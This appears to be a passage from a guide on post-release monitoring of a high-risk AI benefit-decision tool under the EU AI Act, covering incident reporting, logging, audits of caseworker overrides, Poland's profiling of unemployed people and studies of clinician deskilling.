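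The new rules cover products released after 8 December. If a state is late in putting them into national law, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive against a private company and has to use the older national law. For a while, a manufacturer could therefore face different claims over the same insulin pump in Budapest and Vienna.

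## Monitoring misuse and over-reliance after release

The benefit tool's risk file describes caseworkers who used the tool for a few days in a test. A year after release, the authority may have raised the caseworkers' quota, hired new staff or bought a chatbot for writing letters, and caseworkers may have stopped checking a tool they rarely see fail. The provider needs to find out whether its misuse list is still complete and how many wrong refusals caseworkers now accept.

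### What the provider and the authority must collect

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data "actively and systematically", so they can't just wait for complaints. In the European Commission's text, the data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include human oversight under Article 14, so the provider must monitor more than the model's accuracy. Where relevant, it must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, such as a chatbot that writes refusal letters.

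The authority holds most of the useful data, and Article 72 gives the provider no express right to demand it. Under Article 26(5), the authority monitors the tool "on the basis of the instructions for use" and informs the provider where relevant. The provider should therefore specify in the instructions which figures it needs and how often.

According to the European Commission's edition, if the authority has reason to think that the tool may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. Read literally, this doesn't cover risks that arise only because someone ignores the instructions, such as those from the manager's ranking. The authority has to stop the ranking anyway, but the provider may never hear about it unless the instructions also ask for reports of misuse.

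Both articles exempt the sensitive operational data of law enforcement authorities. A company that sells facial recognition software to the police may therefore have to learn about wrongful arrests from court records and the news.

### When a wrong decision becomes a reportable incident

*Article 73*, in the European Commission's edition, requires providers to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which affects people in several member states. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law intended to protect fundamental rights. The provider can send an incomplete report first.

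An incident can be reportable even if a person made the final decision. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis because an AI system analysed a scan incorrectly. The guidance covers intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes unexpected use and unexpected errors by users. A misuse can be foreseeable even if the provider didn't list it, so keeping the list short doesn't reduce the provider's reporting duty. After monitoring has revealed a misuse, the provider can hardly call the next case unexpected.

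The draft sets a much higher bar for fundamental rights. Breaches are reportable only if they interfere significantly with rights "on a large scale", as when a credit-scoring system excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. That phrase isn't in the Act's definition. The Commission's reason is that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that require no action. On this reading, one wrongful refusal by the benefit tool would almost certainly not be reportable, but a pattern of wrongly refusing applicants from one ethnic group probably would be.

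The draft's test of causation also works badly for over-reliance. An incident counts as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. When caseworkers wrongly refuse 120 applicants a year and over-reliance accounts for 70 of them, the chance that it caused any particular refusal is 58%. If better oversight reduces the numbers to 80 and 30, the chance falls to 38%. Over-reliance would then fail the test in each case, although it still harms 30 people a year. The provider should assess such refusals as a group.

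The Commission had still not published the final guidance when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* appeared in summer 2026, about a year after the Act's deadline.

After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For example, if caseworkers overlooked a warning because the screen was confusing, replacing the screen immediately could destroy evidence of what went wrong.

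### Which events to log

Monitoring depends on what the system records. Draft prEN 18229-1, which DIN and the other national standards bodies received for comment in May 2026, covers logging. It has separate clauses on events that help analyse hazardous situations, events that indicate a substantial modification, events for monitoring by the provider, and events for monitoring by the deployer. Another clause covers continual reassessment of which events to log, which makes sense because a newly discovered misuse may involve events that the system doesn't yet log.

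The draft defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that doesn't occur, which would cover a caseworker confirming a refusal without opening the file. But its introductory examples are technical, such as changes in sensor readings, accuracy or security status, so a provider could follow them closely and still learn nothing about the caseworkers using its system.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that such technical logs are not enough to meet the Act's record-keeping duty when people and AI work together. It attributes many serious failures to breakdowns in how people divide tasks, delegate and exercise oversight. ISO/IEC 24970, a draft international standard on which prEN 18229-1 builds, partly fills the gap because, according to VDE, it treats interventions by users or operators as one trigger for logging. This clearly includes overrides,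 but may not include clicks on "confirm".

The benefit tool should record when the recommendation appeared, which documents the caseworker opened, what she decided, and which version of the model and screen she used. It should also record who viewed or exported scores, because those records are the most direct way to discover the manager's ranking.

Deployers must keep logs for at least six months. If an appeal takes longer than that, the authority could delete the record of a refusal before it learns that the refusal was wrong. Under the draft, if harm is irreversible, logs must be kept until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. The authority can repay a lost benefit but can't easily undo an eviction, so the provider should plan for the longer period.

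### What each signal can show

| Signal | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Whether caseworkers ever depart from the tool | It combines caught errors with mistaken overrides |
| Time per decision | That nobody read a long file confirmed in 15 seconds | A file can stay open without anyone reading it |
| Agreement by caseworker and case type | A caseworker who never disagrees, or a type of file that nobody questions | Some caseworkers get easier files, and the tool is better at some types |
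| Off-purpose inputs | Applications from existing recipients, or a sudden rise in incomes of zero | Nobody sees what happens to scores after someone copies them |
| Complaints | Problems nobody thought to measure, such as invented reasons in letters | Applicants can't complain about errors they don't notice |
| Appeals won | Wrongful refusals that someone independent has confirmed | Few applicants appeal, and the results arrive late |
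| Audit of a random sample | How many accepted refusals are wrong | It takes time, and the reviewer can be wrong too |

Several weak signals together can reveal misuse that no single signal would prove. Suppose overrides fall by half in one office but not in the others, and the log shows that the office's manager exported scores the week before. The provider would then have good reason to ask the authority whether the manager is ranking staff.

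### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate is the easiest of these figures to collect, and people tend to read it as a measure of how carefully caseworkers check. Suppose two authorities use the benefit tool, and at each one it recommends 2,000 refusals a year, of which 200 are wrong.

| | Authority A | Authority B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals caught | 120 of 200 | 66 of 200 |
| Sound refusals overridden | 36 of 1,800 | 90 of 1,800 |
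| Total overrides | 156 | 156 |
| Override rate | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Entitled applicants refused | 80 | 134 |

The rates are identical, but B wrongly refuses 54 more people. With one wrong recommendation in ten, the formula is:

override rate = 0.1 × share of errors caught + 0.9 × share of sound refusals overridden

Sound refusals outnumber errors nine to one, so the override rate depends mostly on how often caseworkers override refusals they should accept. The rate would be 7.8% whether the 156 refusals they overrode were all errors or all sound.

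Changes in the override rate are no easier to interpret. In the provider's test, caseworkers caught 40% of the errors and overrode 5% of the sound refusals, which gives an override rate of 8.5%. A fall to 7.8% after release could mean that caseworkers have become much better at review, as at A, or worse, as at B. Setting a target for the rate would also be harmful, because caseworkers could meet it by overriding files at random.

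An audit can show how the two authorities differ. Specialists recheck files without seeing the system's recommendation or the caseworker's decision. At 20 minutes a file, checking all 156 overrides at each authority takes 52 hours. The audit finds that 120 were justified at A but only 66 at B.

The audit also has to include refusals that caseworkers accepted, because the tool's error rate may have changed since the test. Each authority has 1,844 of these. Checking a random sample of 300 takes another 100 hours and would find about 13 wrongful refusals at A and 22 at B, or about 80 and 135 when scaled up to the full year. A's caseworkers therefore caught about 120 of 200 errors (60%), and B's caught 66 of 201 (33%). Allowing for chance in the sample, the 95% ranges are roughly 50% to 75% for A and 26% to 44% for B, so a sample of 300 is just large enough to tell the two authorities apart.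 Each authority can also pay the entitled applicants its audit finds.

Seeded errors measure the share caught more directly. If each authority put 100 fictional wrong refusals through its normal queue in a year, A's caseworkers would catch about 60 and B's about 33. But seeded errors test only the kinds of mistake someone thought to include, while an audit can find new ones. Appeals are much less useful. If one in ten wrongly refused applicants wins an appeal, A will lose 8 appeals and B 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

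### How little Polish clerks changed

Poland's profiling of unemployed people shows how hard it is to interpret an override rate when nobody has audited the decisions. Clerks entered each jobseeker's answers in a computer interview that only seemed open-ended. The question about the main obstacle to finding work, for example, had 22 possible answers, according to HIIG, a Berlin research institute. The algorithm then assigned each jobseeker one of three profiles. HIIG reports that 2% of unemployed people were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

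AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that early statistics indicated clerks rejected the tool's result in just under 1 in 100 cases. It attributes this mainly to lack of time and, to a lesser extent, fear of supervisors. The labour ministry had contributed to the problem by wanting both an advisory tool and more standardised decisions.

The figure shows that clerks changed very few outcomes by overruling the algorithm, but not how many mistakes they approved, which depends on how often the algorithm was wrong. If it assigned 10% of people to the wrong profile, clerks corrected at most one error in ten, but they could have corrected nearly all the errors if it was wrong in only 1% of cases. Clerks may also have changed an answer in the interview to get the profile they wanted, which wouldn't be recorded as an override.

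Restricted access makes it difficult for outsiders to assess whether such algorithms are credible, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"). There were also no appeals to learn from. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, found that profiling excluded many unemployed people from employment programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal. The digital rights group Fundacja Panoptykon, which collected statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewed officials and unemployed people, recommended giving them that right. Appeals would have protected jobseekers and given the ministry some evidence of where the profiles were wrong.

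### Whether people lose the skill to check

Over-reliance could become harder to correct if people get worse at the task itself after using a system for long enough. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

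The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the study was observational, and *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that seasonal variation, a general trend or a different mix of patients could also explain the drop. Its search found no other direct evidence of lost skill. Doctors may also have been less attentive without having lost any skill. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* says it's uncertain whether changes in focus or in where doctors look are responsible.

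A later trial in Norway found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a different measure from the one used in the Polish study.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
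|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's result after AI differed significantly from its result before. The inexperienced doctors did better while they had AI, but there is no good evidence that they kept the improvement.

The Norwegian trial was prospective and followed the same doctors throughout, so it deserves at least as much weight as the Polish study. But it doesn't rule out a moderate loss of skill, because the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The trial also had no comparison group that never used AI. Together, the two studies justify checking for a loss of skill but not assuming one.

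The benefit tool's provider has reason to check this because its plan to withhold 300 doubtful recommendations assumes that caseworkers deciding alone wrongly refuse 25% of the entitled applicants in those cases. If that rate rose to 35%, the expected number of wrongful refusals would rise from 78 to 90 a year. The authority could have caseworkers decide a small random share of files without a recommendation each month and have specialists recheck them. This would also give caseworkers some practice at working without the tool.

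### What should trigger a new risk analysis

The provider should decide before release which results will send it back to the risk analysis. For the benefit tool, besides a new model or screen, these could be:

- an audit that finds 20 or more wrongful refusals among 300 accepted ones;
- a clear change in the tool's error rate, or errors that fall mainly on one group;
- a misuse that isn't on the list, or one that is far more common than the provider assumed;
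- a higher quota, many new staff or a new system that imports the scores;
- a marked fall in how well caseworkers decide without the tool;
- a serious incident, for which Article 73 requires a risk assessment in any case.

An authority like A would reach the threshold of 20 by chance in about 3% of yearly audits, and one like B in about 70%. A lower threshold would catch authorities like B more often but also cause more false alarms.

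The new analysis doesn't always have to start from the beginning. If the authority connects the tool to its personnel software, the provider may need only to add a row to the misuse list and block the import. If caseworkers accept far more wrong refusals than the provider assumed in its risk file, it has to reassess whether the overall risk is acceptable. In the meantime, it can switch off the recommendations for the worst-affected type of application. It should also check its other customers, because their staff may have developed the same habit.

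### Monitoring caseworkers without policing them

A manager could also use the log to rank caseworkers by how fast they work, which would be even more harmful than the ranking based on scores.

There is still a good argument for looking at individual caseworkers. Suppose ten caseworkers each see 20 wrong recommendations to refuse a benefit in a year. Nine of them accept 40%, and the tenth has stopped opening files and accepts all 20. The office as a whole then accepts 46% instead of 40%, which looks like chance variation, but the tenth caseworker has denied the benefit to all 20 entitled applicants.

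Close monitoring can make caseworkers' jobs worse and the data less reliable. Caseworkers who know that the software times them will leave files open for longer, whether or not they are reading them. If the quota allows only 6 minutes for a file that needs 20, data on individual caseworkers makes the authority's failure look like theirs.

The Act gives only limited guidance on how closely an employer may watch its workers. The employer's duty to inform them doesn't settle the question, and data protection and employment law set further limits. Draft prEN 18229-1 has a clause on privacy in logs and defines de-identification as removing the link between the data and the person.

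The authority could sensibly replace caseworkers' names with codes in the log and send the provider only totals. One analyst at the authority could look up a caseworker's name if that person met a condition that workers' representatives had agreed to in advance, such as confirming refusals for a week without opening any documents. The authority should then first ask about workload and training. If several caseworkers met the condition in the same week, the quota would be a more likely cause than carelessness.

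The audit doesn't require caseworkers' names, because specialists recheck only the files. It is also the best measure of wrongful refusals, so an authority that pays for a good audit has little reason to record keystrokes or track where caseworkers look. Reporting errors should take little effort. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* calls feedback on AI errors vital but warns against significantly burdening staff. A caseworker could report a wrong recommendation with one click when she overrides it, and the authority should count any time she spends explaining the error towards her quota.
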